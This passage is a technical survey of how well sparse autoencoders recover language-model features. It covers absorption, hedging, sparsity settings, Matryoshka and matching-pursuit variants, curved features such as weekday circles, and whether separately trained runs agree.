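Spelling provides nested features with known labels. For example, a feature for the word "short" is nested within a feature for words that start with S. Chanin and colleagues trained simple classifiers called linear probes to read a word's first letter from the activations of Gemma 2 2B. They then searched Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs, for the latents that best matched each probe. No SAE did as well as the probes.

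One latent in layer 3 looked like a detector for words starting with S, with an F1 score (which combines false alarms and misses) of 0.81. It fired on the other S words in a test prompt but not on "short", where a latent for that specific word fired instead. The "short" latent's atom had a cosine of 0.12 with the probe's direction for S, about a fifth of the main latent's. But it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of that direction.

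To check that the model used this contribution, Chanin and colleagues set the "short" latent to zero. This reduced the model's preference for the letter S far more than removing any other latent. When they removed the S component from the atom before zeroing the latent, the effect disappeared.

"A is for Absorption" reports absorption in every language model SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. The count is conservative because it misses cases where the main latent fires weakly or where several latents share the absorbed direction. This matters for safety because a latent that seems to track deception could also fail to fire on some deceptive inputs, and someone who looked only at the inputs where it fires would not see those failures.

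Absorption leaves a general latent that fails to activate on some inputs where its feature is present. Feature splitting instead replaces the general latent with several specific ones, as when a "mathematics" latent in a small SAE is replaced by "algebra" and "geometry" latents in a larger one. Splitting can be harmless, as in one Gemma Scope SAE that had separate latents for words starting with "l" and with "L", which together detected the letter as a single latent would.

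### Too few latents

Making the SAE narrower reduces absorption but mixes features in another way. On the same dog and labrador data, an SAE with one latent and no offset has a mean squared error of 0.10 if the latent represents "dog" and ignores "labrador". The error is lowest, at about 0.06, when the latent mixes the two features by tilting 22.5 degrees towards "labrador", because labradors make up a third of the dog inputs.

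Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) call this hedging in *Feature Hedging*. Reconstruction error causes hedging, whereas the sparsity penalty causes absorption. A heavier penalty doesn't prevent hedging in a nested pair, because mixing some of the "labrador" feature into the dog latent doesn't make that latent fire more often.

Hedging, in which a latent mixes in part of a feature that has no latent of its own, can occur without nesting. In experiments with two features and a one-latent SAE, a positive correlation between the features could add some of the missing feature to the latent, and a negative correlation subtracted some. When the features were independent, the latent represented only its own feature, although the SAE's offset included the missing feature's average contribution. An SAE with a latent for each feature recovered both despite the correlation.

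One experiment tested for hedging in Gemma 2 2B by adding 64 latents to a trained SAE and training it further, alongside an unchanged copy. If the old atoms had contained parts of the features that the new latents now represented, those parts should move out. The old atoms shifted along the new directions by more than chance. The shift was much larger in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it was still above zero at 65,536. In one test with a single added latent, the new latent responded to stylesheets in web pages. The old latent that lost most of this direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly to link stylesheets.

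Adjusting an SAE's width therefore can't avoid both hedging and absorption. Widening it reduces hedging but gives it more specific latents that can absorb general ones.

### Too few active latents

The sparsity setting can cause the same kind of mixing in an SAE of the right width. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, generated data from five perpendicular features in 20 dimensions, with two active on average. The first feature was positively correlated with each of the other four. An SAE that allowed an average of two active latents recovered all five features. They then started another SAE at the correct dictionary but allowed an average of only 1.8 active latents. Training moved it away from that dictionary, and the latents for the other four features each took on some of the first feature. When the correlations were negative, those latents took on negative amounts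 of it.

A larger test had 50 features in 100 dimensions, with 11 active on average. An SAE limited to $k = 5$ active latents learned a wrong dictionary with a mean squared error of 2.73, while the true dictionary had an error of 4.88 under the same limit. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that when $k$ is below the true average number of active features, the true dictionary isn't a local minimum of the error, so better training would not help. The atoms were perpendicular and there was no superposition, which are easy conditions for uniqueness, so the failure came entirely from the choice of $k$.

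Setting $k$ too high also produced mixed latents but left many others correct, whereas a low $k$ damaged every latent. A high $k$ was also easier to recover from. An SAE that started with 20 active latents and gradually came down to 11 found the true features, while one that started with two and went up to 11 still had many wrong latents at the end.

Researchers often compare SAE designs by their reconstruction error at a given sparsity. If that sparsity is below the true $k$, a mixed SAE would rank above a perfect one.

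Nobody knows the true $k$ for a real network. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest using the average absolute cosine between atoms as a guide, since mixing the same features into many latents makes their atoms more alike. In the synthetic data, this average was lowest at the correct value of 11. In SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply once $k$ fell below about 200, and the latents were also best at detecting known concepts around that value. Many public SAEs use fewer than 100 active latents. For one Gemma layer, the average was nearly flat over a wide range of $k$ above about 200, so the method is better at showing that $k$ is too low than at finding the right value.

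If the right $k$ is near 200, the coherence guarantees do not apply. In Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions, the Welch bound limits the guarantee to $k \le 25$ even for the best-spread set of 32,768 atoms. A researcher who lowers $k$ to meet the conditions for unique codes may learn the wrong dictionary.

### What an optimal dictionary can contain

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) derives conditions that every optimal dictionary must meet, without assuming that sparse features generated the data. It studies the idealised problem of minimising squared error plus a penalty on total strength, with non-negative codes, atoms of length one and no restriction on the encoder.

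For two features that are each sometimes off, let $\theta$ be the angle between their atoms and $\bar z_2$ the second feature's average strength. One of the conditions is that $-\cos\theta$ must lie between the smallest and largest values of

$$\frac{z_2-\bar z_2}{\bar z_2}\quad\text{on inputs where } z_1=0$$

The same condition must hold with the features exchanged. With more features, the interval becomes a convex hull, the smallest convex region containing a set of points. Here the points are the codes on inputs where feature 1 is off, with each entry centred and rescaled as above. The list of negated cosines between atom 1 and all the atoms must lie inside this hull.

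The condition ensures that no small exchange between features can lower the penalty. An exchange adds some of one feature's activity to another's or subtracts it, as the nested identity does. Strengths can't be negative, but subtracting feature 2's activity from feature 1's would make feature 1's strength negative on inputs where feature 2 is active and feature 1 is off. Such inputs, if there are any, can prevent the exchange from lowering the penalty.

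In a nested pair such as "dog" and "labrador", "labrador" is always off when "dog" is off, so the expression above always equals $-1$. The condition then requires $\cos\theta = 1$, so the two atoms must be identical. An optimal dictionary therefore can't contain both "dog" and "labrador" as separate directions. Absorption replaces them with "dog but not labrador" and "labrador", which are never active together and satisfy the condition.

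A related condition applies when the dictionary leaves out a feature. If the dictionary has a latent for "dog" but none for "labrador", the dog atom must include some of the labrador direction, even if the two features' directions are perpendicular. This mixing, called hedging, is therefore also a property of the optimum.

The condition depends on the range of strengths, not on how often they occur. A single input with a strong labrador feature and no dog feature could be enough for the pair to pass. However, the condition is necessary but not sufficient for recovering the correct features. In the toy experiment by Chanin and colleagues, the SAE partly absorbed the parent feature even though the child appeared without the parent 5% of the time.

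Dorrell tested a public SAE trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. Among about 3,700 sufficiently active latents, none of the roughly 14 million ordered pairs violated the condition, and neither did samples of up to 100 latents tested together. Activations from other layers did produce violations, more often the further they were from layer 8. English Wikipedia produced no pairwise violations, but French and German Wikipedia and computer code did. For example, a latent for French loanwords was rare in the training text but fired widely on French Wikipedia. There it fired every time a latent for words like "as" did, which made the two a nested pair.

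The clean result on familiar text shows that training had worked, but GPT-2 may still have nested features, because an optimal dictionary would hide them. The theory also applies only to a penalty on total strength. A TopK SAE with enough active latents benefits less from merging a parent and child, and Peng and colleagues report that parent features reappear in very wide TopK SAEs.

### Splitting without end

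Extra latents can cause problems even when features are independent. Dorrell credits Till (2024) with the argument that an SAE with enough latents should represent combinations of features instead of the features themselves. Suppose "red" and "triangle" have perpendicular atoms and strength 1. Representing a red triangle with these two latents takes a total strength of 2, while a single "red triangle" latent would need only 1.41. If each feature is active on 10% of inputs, independently, adding this latent lowers the expected total strength from 0.200 to 0.194. This reduction is small, but there is no penalty for having the spare latent.

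The same reasoning applies to every input that uses two or more atoms. With non-negative strengths,

$$\|z_1a_1+z_2a_2\|\le z_1+z_2$$

and the two sides are equal only if the atoms point the same way or one of the strengths is zero. An atom aimed directly at the activation is therefore always cheaper than a mixture. Dorrell shows that in a wide enough dictionary, an optimal solution gives each ray of data its own atom. A ray here is a half-line starting from the SAE's offset $b$, and activations very close to $b$ need no atom at all.

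Feature splitting stops only when each distinct ray in the data has its own atom. If activations vary continuously, that takes about one atom per training example. The data then determine the dictionary in a sense, but the dictionary is only a list of the data. Uniqueness theorems avoid this by fixing the dictionary's size or requiring the smallest dictionary that fits the data.

An SAE can split a feature that has no parts, as an example with two Gaussian clouds shows, a setting that Makelov and colleagues have used. The activations lie in a plane, in clouds centred on $(10,0)$ and $(0,10)$, with random variation of variance 1 in every direction. The natural description has one atom per cloud. If each input may use only one latent, this leaves a mean squared error of 1 from the sideways variation. Giving each cloud two atoms, tilted about 4.6 degrees to either side of its centre, reduces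 the error to about 0.37 with the same number of active latents. Each new latent would fire consistently on half of a cloud, but the boundary between the halves is arbitrary because the variation within a cloud is only noise.

### When the children disappear

*HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) studies when an SAE should keep only the parent feature. The paper also calls this absorption, but here a general direction replaces the specific ones, which is nearly the reverse of the effect in spelling.

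In their model, each child atom is $v + \alpha r_i$. The direction $v$ is common to the family, the $r_i$ are perpendicular to $v$ and to each other, and $\alpha$ says how distinctive the children are. Suppose $n$ children are active and each active latent costs $\rho$. Using an atom for each child costs $n\rho$ and reconstructs exactly. Using only $v$ costs $\rho$ but leaves a squared error of $\alpha^2n$. The parent alone is cheaper when

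$$\rho\ge\frac{\alpha^2n}{n-1}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, this boundary is 0.5 for two active children and about 0.28 for ten. With only one active child, using the parent latent never gives a lower loss, because either choice uses one latent and the child's reconstruction is exact. The formula therefore predicts no collapse for mutually exclusive categories, such as the breed of a single dog.

The comparison leaves out Till's alternative, an atom for the exact combination of active children. This atom uses one latent and has no error, so it beats both strategies at any penalty. The boundary matters only when the SAE is too narrow to have an atom for each common combination.

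Zhang and colleagues report that the switch came within 15% of the formula's prediction in all 30 synthetic settings, but that check only compared the losses of the two strategies. Trained TopK SAEs are a better test, and they switched close to the predicted point in 12 of 16 settings.

For Pythia-160M, Zhang and colleagues took families of related nouns and measured how much better the SAE's atoms matched the parent direction than the child directions. On new families, this gap followed the predicted order, with partial correlations of $-0.61$ in layer 6 and $-0.91$ in layer 11. Random regroupings of the children didn't reproduce these correlations. They had dropped their preregistered measure because it mostly reflected family size. They used a different replacement in each layer, but they chose both before testing the new families, which makes the result more credible.

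Adding the parent direction to the model's activations raised the score of the parent word, but adding a child direction had the same median effect. The experiment is therefore evidence for a subspace shared by the family, but not for a distinct parent atom. This fits the nested identity, in which every alternative dictionary spans the same plane.

### Matryoshka SAEs

*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) changes the training loss to protect general features. The method orders the latents and sets several cutoffs. The latents before each cutoff must reconstruct the activation without the later ones, and the loss sums these reconstruction errors. Early latents therefore have to be useful on many inputs.

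In the dog and labrador example, suppose the first latent must also reconstruct the input by itself. It leaves an error of 0.10 with the true dictionary and 0.20 with the absorbed one, where it does not activate on labradors. Unless the sparsity penalty is large, this extra error outweighs the reduction in total activation strength from absorption.

On synthetic data with a tree of features, a standard SAE absorbed the parent features, while a Matryoshka SAE recovered the true features with little overlap. On Gemma 2 2B, with 40 active latents, Matryoshka SAEs had much less absorption and slightly worse reconstruction.

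But a first latent that must work alone is a one-latent SAE, and we have seen that such a latent does best when it tilts towards "labrador". Chanin and colleagues therefore argue that Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption but increase hedging. Absorption makes the parent's encoder subtract the child, while hedging makes it add some of the child, so they gave the inner reconstructions less weight to make the two errors cancel. In a toy model with one parent and three children, a weight of 0.25 gave nearly perfect features. On Gemma 2 2B, making each level's weight 0.75 times that of the next larger level improved several benchmarks. However, the right balance differs between features, so a single weight can't always remove both errors.

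The nested loss breaks the tie between exact answers. If we hold the dog atom fixed in the nested identity, the first latent leaves a remainder of $z_c(a_c - \lambda a_p)$. For atoms of length one, this remainder is smallest at $\lambda = a_p^\top a_c$, where it is perpendicular to $a_p$. The loss is therefore lowest when the labrador atom is at right angles to the dog atom. If the true atoms have a cosine of 0.6, this labrador atom has a cosine of only 0.8 with the true one. A Matryoshka SAE adds a convention about hierarchies, and it recovers the child's direction only if the network represents hierarchies the same way.

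*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that the nested loss keeps early features general but doesn't ensure that they recur across training runs or sparsity levels.

### Matching-pursuit SAEs

In *From Flat to Hierarchical*, Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) change the encoder instead. Their MP-SAE uses matching pursuit, which works like orthogonal matching pursuit but doesn't refit the strengths of the atoms already chosen. The encoder chooses each atom using only what remains of the activation, so a later atom can capture something that was hidden until the encoder subtracted an earlier atom's contribution.

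After each step of MP-SAE, the remainder is perpendicular to the atom just chosen. If two features vary in strength, a second step can complete the reconstruction exactly only if the two atoms are perpendicular. MP-SAE therefore favours perpendicular parent and child atoms, as the Matryoshka loss does. Costa and colleagues justify this with earlier evidence from Park and colleagues that language models tend to represent parent and child concepts in perpendicular subspaces, while concepts at the same level overlap.

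Of the SAEs tested on synthetic trees with this geometry, including Matryoshka SAEs, only MP-SAE preserved both the overlap within levels and the right angles between them. The test suits MP-SAE because the true features followed the rule that its encoder favours. MP-SAE also found meaningful features in vision-language models. Users can add encoding steps after training without making its reconstruction worse.

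Matching pursuit doesn't rule out absorption, however. If "dog" and "labrador" always have strength 1, the absorbed dictionary reconstructs every input in one step, while the true dictionary needs two for labradors. If two steps are allowed, both dictionaries have zero error, so the reconstruction loss can't distinguish them. If only one is allowed, the absorbed dictionary has lower error.

There is also no proof that separately trained MP-SAEs must agree. Nelson and colleagues' results on Pythia-160M are discouraging because both their five-step encoder and orthogonal matching pursuit made the codes from different runs less alike.

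## Features that fill a plane or a curve

If one feature (the child) is active only when another (the parent) is, the data can determine the parent's direction but not the child's. If two features are only ever active together, the data can't determine either direction.

Suppose the atoms are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and three inputs have codes $(3,1)$, $(-1,2)$ and $(3,-2)$. The atoms $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ represent the same activations with codes $(2,1)$, $(0.5,-1.5)$ and $(0.5,2.5)$. Any two atoms that aren't parallel would also represent these activations, as in the earlier example of inputs that mix two features freely.

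The plane itself can still be identifiable. In a larger dictionary, every support that contains one of these atoms also contains the other, so intersecting the supports' subspaces can recover the plane but never a line within it. If the distribution of strengths meets ICA's conditions, ICA can find the original atoms. But if the activations are spread evenly around a circle, no pair of directions stands out.

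### What non-negative codes add

If strengths can't be negative, two atoms can only produce activations in the wedge between them. Any other pair that fits the data must also span a wedge containing all of it, so its wedge can be wider but not narrower. The SAE penalty on total strength is lowest for the narrowest wedge that contains the data. For example, an activation of length one halfway between two unit atoms needs a total strength of 1.41 if each atom is 45 degrees away and 2 if each is 60 degrees away.

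The narrowest wedge is the true one only if the data reach its edges, meaning that each feature is sometimes negligible compared with the other. Suppose the atoms are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ but both strengths always lie between 1 and 2. All the activations then lie between the directions $(2,1)$ and $(1,2)$, so these directions also make a valid dictionary. For example, $(1,1)$ is one third of their sum. Each rival atom is about 27 degrees from the nearest true one, and the penalty is lower for the rival pair. A TopK SAE that can use two latents on every input has the same loss with either pair.

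In three or more dimensions, the wedge becomes a cone, which can have more edges than the space has dimensions. A cone with a circular cross-section has an edge through every point of the circle. One could recover all of these edges from the data, but no finite set of atoms would generate the cone exactly.

### Circles and curves in language models

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found multidimensional features in language models. They call such a feature irreducible if no rotation and shift splits it into two parts that are independent or that never occur together. A feature combining latitude and longitude might be reducible because the two are roughly independent. A feature for dog breeds might be reducible because a dog usually has only one breed.

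To find candidate features, Engels and colleagues grouped SAE atoms by cosine similarity and reconstructed activations from one group at a time. In the reconstructions from three GPT-2 groups, the days of the week, the months and the years of the 20th century lay around circles in calendar order. The radius varied with the feature's intensity, so they suggest the overall shape is closer to a cone.

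Engels and colleagues also tested whether models use these circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday problems and 125 of 144 month problems correctly. They then moved the starting day to another point on its circle and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation.

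The weekday circle may nevertheless consist of seven separate states. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) moved activations steadily around the circle in an early layer of Llama 3.1 8B. The output changed slowly near each day and quickly between days. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early" and "very late" shift a day towards its neighbours, which suggested a continuous scale of time. Gupta and colleagues reproduced such shifts, but clock times moved activations by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" had a similar effect. Moving activations halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large move off the circle, along a direction that separates late from early times, changed it by one to two hours.

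When a prompt was ambiguous between two days, the activation moved inwards along one day's spoke, not around the circle towards the other day. Seven ordinary atoms with varying strengths would produce this pattern. If most texts name one day at a time, sparsity could identify all seven atoms even though they share a plane. But days are discrete, and Gupta and colleagues leave continuous quantities such as colour to future work.

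The number of characters since the last line break, which a model needs to predict the next break, is a better candidate for a continuous curve. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) averaged Claude 3.5 Haiku's activations for each count from 1 to 150. The averages trace a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variance. Ten latents cover the curve, each active over a range of counts, with about two active at a time. Replacing the part of an activation that lies in those six dimensions with the average for another count changed whether the model broke the line.

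### Covering a circle with atoms

Two atoms with signed strengths can represent every point on a circle, but both must be active almost everywhere on it. Engels and colleagues argue that a sparsity penalty therefore favours many atoms, each covering a short arc. If strengths must be non-negative, two atoms can't represent a whole circle centred on the origin.

Suppose the activations are spread evenly around a circle of radius one, with $n$ evenly spaced atoms of length one. If only the nearest atom may be active, the mean squared error is

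$$\frac12-\frac{n}{4\pi}\sin\frac{2\pi}{n}$$

If the two nearest atoms may be active, the reconstruction is exact and the average total strength is $\tan(\pi/n)/(\pi/n)$.

| Atoms | Squared error, one active | Total strength, two active |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.182 | 1.273 |
| 7 | 0.064 | 1.073 |
| 12 | 0.023 | 1.023 |
| 24 | 0.006 | 1.006 |

Each additional atom helps, but less than the one before. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained ReLU SAEs on a circle and found that covering it with more latents reduced the loss slightly. The number of atoms on the circle therefore depends on how many are not needed for other features. Their placement is also arbitrary, because rotating them all by the same angle changes neither column of the table.

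A real curve may lack this symmetry. Gurnee and colleagues compared dictionaries of three sizes and found latents that responded to very similar ranges of character counts. They describe this way of dividing the curve as "in some sense canonical" and suggest that the start of the line anchors it. This is evidence against arbitrary placement, at least on a curve with a natural endpoint. However, the latents weren't completely fixed, since three of them covered roughly the same range of counts but responded differently to line width.

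Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, describe three ways in which an SAE can represent a curve or surface:

- **Capture.** A small, fixed group of atoms spans the subspace and represents every point.
- **Shattering.** Different atoms represent different parts, with almost no overlap.
- **Dilution.** Many overlapping atoms represent each part, and no small group accounts for the whole.

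All three can reconstruct the same activations well. Even within one of them, several bases or arrangements of atoms can be equally valid. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this explains why separate training runs disagree.

The synthetic data combined circles, spheres, spirals and other shapes, four at a time. TopK SAEs came closest to capture when $k$, the number of active latents, was about four, and moved towards dilution as $k$ rose. On layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, SAEs of five designs all needed many more atoms than the shapes had dimensions. For calendar years, most SAEs had some latents that responded to the last digit and others that responded to the decade.

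Bhalla and colleagues also compared the SAEs with one another. The atoms matched poorly, and so did the codes on random text. But on inputs from a single curve or surface, the codes gave very similar coordinates. This supports the idea that the SAEs divide up the same shapes differently. The SAEs differed in design, though, so the mismatch can't be attributed to starting weights alone.

They also prove a theorem about capture. If some $r$ atoms span an $r$-dimensional subspace, the coherence is below $1/(2r-1)$ and the reconstruction is accurate, an ideal sparse solver will use those atoms. The theorem doesn't rule out another dictionary with different atoms in the same subspace. It also doesn't apply to a finely covered circle, because the coherence limit for a plane is $\tfrac13$ and neighbouring atoms in a set of 12 evenly spaced around the circle have a cosine of 0.87.

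### Unstable latents in a shared subspace

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed test of this explanation in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, with 16,384 latents and $k = 64$. The runs used the same data in the same order and differed only in their starting weights. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had an atom with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it.

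On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but few latents were near this average. Around half were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of runs, while 8 to 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Longer training didn't remove the unstable group, which levelled off at about 8% of latents after 10 billion tokens.

Unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and they mostly responded to spelling. The word "substring" appeared in the automatically generated descriptions of 39% of unstable latents and 11% of stable ones. To compare their importance, Gerasimov and colleagues switched off four unstable latents for every stable one. At the average firing rates, this removes about 1.6 times as many activations, yet it had much less effect on both the reconstruction and the model's next-word predictions. Unstable latents may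 matter little because they are arbitrary, but the causation could also be reversed, since training does little to determine the direction of a latent that barely affects the reconstruction.

The directions of the unstable atoms were not random. The main directions that summarised the unstable atoms in one run summarised those in another almost as well. A classifier trained to recognise unstable atoms by their direction in one run worked about as well in other runs. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that different runs often produce different bases for the same region of activation space.

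That region is large, however. By one measure, the unstable atoms effectively used about 450 to 500 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions (59 to 65%), and the stable atoms used about 620. Agreement on a region this large doesn't show that the runs agree on the small planes within it, where a free choice of basis would make individual atoms unidentifiable.

An experiment with a synthetic dictionary showed that a shared subspace can produce unstable latents. The dictionary had 100 atoms in 32 dimensions, of which 80 pointed in general directions and 20 lay in a single plane. Each activation was the sum of eight atoms, all with strength 1. Sparse autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, but latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The subspaces spanned by these latents were still much more alike across runs than expected by chance.

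Unlike in exact co-occurrence, the data here do contain information about the 20 atoms. If all sets of eight active atoms are equally likely, exactly one of the 20 is active on about 34% of inputs. Gerasimov and colleagues partly recovered the atoms from these inputs by subtracting the 80 well-recovered features and clustering what remained. So the SAEs had missed at least some structure that can be recovered from the activations.

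A different basis for the plane can't fully explain the low reappearance rate either. A cosine of 0.7 is an angle of about 46 degrees, so a run with four latents spaced evenly around the plane would contain a match for any direction in it. Many latents must have pointed partly out of the plane, or some runs must have had no match for many directions in it.

The training objective also affects stability. Raising $k$ from 32 to 80 increased the share of unstable latents from 5% to 12%. ReLU SAEs with a penalty on total strength had almost no unstable latents, but they reconstructed less accurately than TopK SAEs of similar sparsity. Their stability would make sense if the penalty favors one basis among several that are equally good under the TopK objective, although stability alone doesn't show that the favored basis is the right one.

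Gerasimov and colleagues also built a dictionary from the latents that reappeared most often across runs. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable latents. Some of its latents moved towards less reproducible directions during this training, which suggests that these directions help with reconstruction. On a randomly initialised GPT-2, the stable group largely disappeared, although many latents were still easy to describe. The researchers caution that their results don't prove that every unstable latent comes from a shared subspace.

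### The subspace as the unit of identification

If individual atoms aren't identifiable, we could instead ask whether groups of them are. Michaud and colleagues write an activation as a sum of contributions from subspaces. In the notation used here, if $A_g$ contains the atoms of group $g$ and $z_g$ their strengths,

$$x=\sum_g A_gz_g=\sum_g (A_gM_g)(M_g^{-1}z_g)$$

for any invertible matrices $M_g$. Changing the basis inside a group changes its atoms and strengths but not its contribution $A_gz_g$. A curve is a set of such contributions, so it doesn't depend on the basis either.

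The spark argument extends to groups of atoms. If at most $k$ groups are active and the atoms in any $2k$ groups are linearly independent, each group's contribution is unique. With $r$ atoms per group, this requires $2kr \le d$, so for $d = 768$ and $k = 40$ a group can have at most nine dimensions.

Intersecting the spans of different supports can recover unknown subspaces, just as it recovers single atoms, if the groups occur in rich enough combinations and each support has enough varied activations. This determines the subspaces uniquely but leaves the basis within each one arbitrary. Independent subspace analysis has a similar guarantee but relies on independence between groups instead of sparsity.

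*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) groups the atoms of its dictionary and measures a group's activity by the length of its code. If the atoms in a group are perpendicular unit vectors, rotating them doesn't change this length, so the measurement doesn't depend on the arbitrary choice of basis.

Researchers have to find the groups, and reconstruction doesn't determine them. Merging two groups always gives another valid description, often with fewer groups active. In the extreme, a single group containing every direction reconstructs all the activations without explaining them. We therefore need a rule for when to stop merging, such as Engels and colleagues' requirement that no group splits into independent or mutually exclusive parts. Real features meet this requirement only to a degree, so researchers have to choose a cutoff.

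We also need to decide which atoms of a trained SAE belong together. Engels and colleagues grouped atoms that point in similar directions, but Bhalla and colleagues found that this failed to separate the latents for days, colours and temperature. The atoms that span a subspace can be perpendicular to one another, and atoms on distant parts of a curve can point in very different directions. Grouping latents by how often they fire together worked better, as did a statistical model that estimates how strongly each pair is linked after accounting for the other latents. But separate features that often occur together, such as Wimbledon and tennis, can also be directly linked, so a strong link doesn't show that two latents belong to one two-dimensional feature.

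## Whether separately trained dictionaries agree

If activations determine one dictionary and training finds it, separate runs must return the same atoms, up to order, scale and sign. Researchers can test this on a real network without knowing its true features. They usually train several SAEs on the same activations, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights, and compare the dictionaries. If the dictionaries clearly differ, at most one of them can be right. Agreement is weaker evidence, because every run could make the same mistake.

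In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) found that the most consistent of six methods was also the least accurate. They compared dictionaries from different runs on DINOv2, a vision model, and separately tested whether each method could detect the objects in collages of four. Convex NMF, a classical matrix factorization method, had the highest consistency, with an average cosine of 0.93 between matched atoms, and the lowest detection accuracy, at 76%. TopK SAEs scored 0.54 for consistency and 81% for accuracy.

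SAEs can share errors too. Wang and colleagues trained ordinary SAEs on synthetic data with 100 known atoms in 80 dimensions. Matched atoms from two runs had an average cosine of 0.57 with each other but only 0.48 with the true atoms. If the runs' errors were unrelated, the two runs would resemble each other less than either resembled the truth. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that interpretability research should prioritize agreement, which they treat as a practical lower bound on recovery of the truth. Wang and colleagues' result is a counterexample to that bound.

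Agreement between runs can also understate how well an SAE recovers the true features. When Song and colleagues gave an SAE 160 latents for 80 true features, the average cosine similarity was 0.95 with the true features but 0.77 between runs. The first average includes only the 80 latents matched to true features, while the second also includes the 80 spare latents, which can differ from run to run.

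### How to compare two dictionaries

The order of latents in an SAE is arbitrary, so comparing two SAEs requires matching their latents first. The simplest rule pairs each latent with the nearest one in the other SAE, even if several latents share a match. The Hungarian algorithm instead finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine similarity.

Suppose latents 1 and 2 of one SAE have cosine similarities of 0.9 and 0.8, respectively, with latent A of another SAE, and 0.4 and 0.2 with latent B. Under the nearest-counterpart rule, both match A, with an average similarity of 0.85. The Hungarian algorithm pairs 1 with B and 2 with A, because $0.4 + 0.8$ is more than $0.9 + 0.2$. The average is then 0.6, and only one pair passes the usual threshold of 0.7.

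This choice seems to matter little in practice. Gerasimov and colleagues measured how often each latent reappears across runs and got nearly the same matched latents with both rules. The criterion for a match matters much more. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) match the encoder directions and the atoms separately. They call a feature shared only if both matchings pair the same two latents and both cosines are at least 0.7.

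*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) applied several measures to the same SAEs, trained on images of handwritten digits. The average cosine with the nearest atom was 0.48, and 48% of latents had a counterpart with a cosine above 0.7. Under the stricter rule, only 1.7% were shared. The encoder directions probably recurred much less than the atoms did.

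An average cosine also needs to be compared with the value expected by chance. In one of Song and colleagues' synthetic tests, 80 latents matched 800 true atoms with an average cosine of about 0.74. But the activations had only 20 dimensions, where a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.67 with the nearest of 800 random atoms. In the 768 dimensions of Pythia-160M, a random direction would have a cosine of only about 0.15 with the nearest of 16,384 random atoms.

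None of these measures compares codes, and Nelson and colleagues found that runs with similar atoms could still activate quite different latents. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) checked the codes of latents whose atoms recurred in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*. The activity of matched latents had a median correlation of 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-best match. Latents that pass the threshold therefore usually respond to the same inputs.

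### Estimates for language models

Paulo and Belrose trained TopK SAEs with 131,072 latents on one layer of Llama 3 8B, and only about 30% of the features were shared between two seeds. For SAEs with 32,768 latents on Pythia-160M, 42% were shared. Most pairs of features were either close matches or largely unrelated.

The share of latents without a counterpart fell slowly as more SAEs were compared. With nine SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE still had no counterpart in the other eight. The best-fitting curve levelled off above zero, which suggests that some latents would never recur.

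Latents without counterparts were harder to describe on average, but some had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity with 87% accuracy. Its closest match in the other run had a cosine similarity of only about 0.10. A single run can therefore miss features meaningful to people. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful decomposition but not a complete list of the features the model uses. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, advises researchers to report stability across seeds and to present SAE features as one valid approximation.

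Song and colleagues are more optimistic. Their TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M, with 16,384 latents, had an average matched cosine of 0.80. For pairs with a cosine above 0.58, a language model rated the similarity of the latents' descriptions at 8.3 out of 10. However, Song and colleagues had chosen the training settings that gave the highest agreement, so 0.80 is closer to a best case than a typical one.

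### Does exact reconstruction guarantee agreement?

Song and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect agreement from TopK SAEs. Let $E$ be the encoder. If decoding a code and encoding the result always returns the original code,

$$E(Az)=z\quad\text{for every } z \text{ with at most } k \text{ nonzero entries,}$$

then $\mathrm{spark}(A) > 2k$. The proof is short. If two such codes gave the same activation, the encoder would have to return both of them for that one input, so they must be equal. Hillar and Sommer's theorem then gives a unique dictionary, if the data are rich enough.

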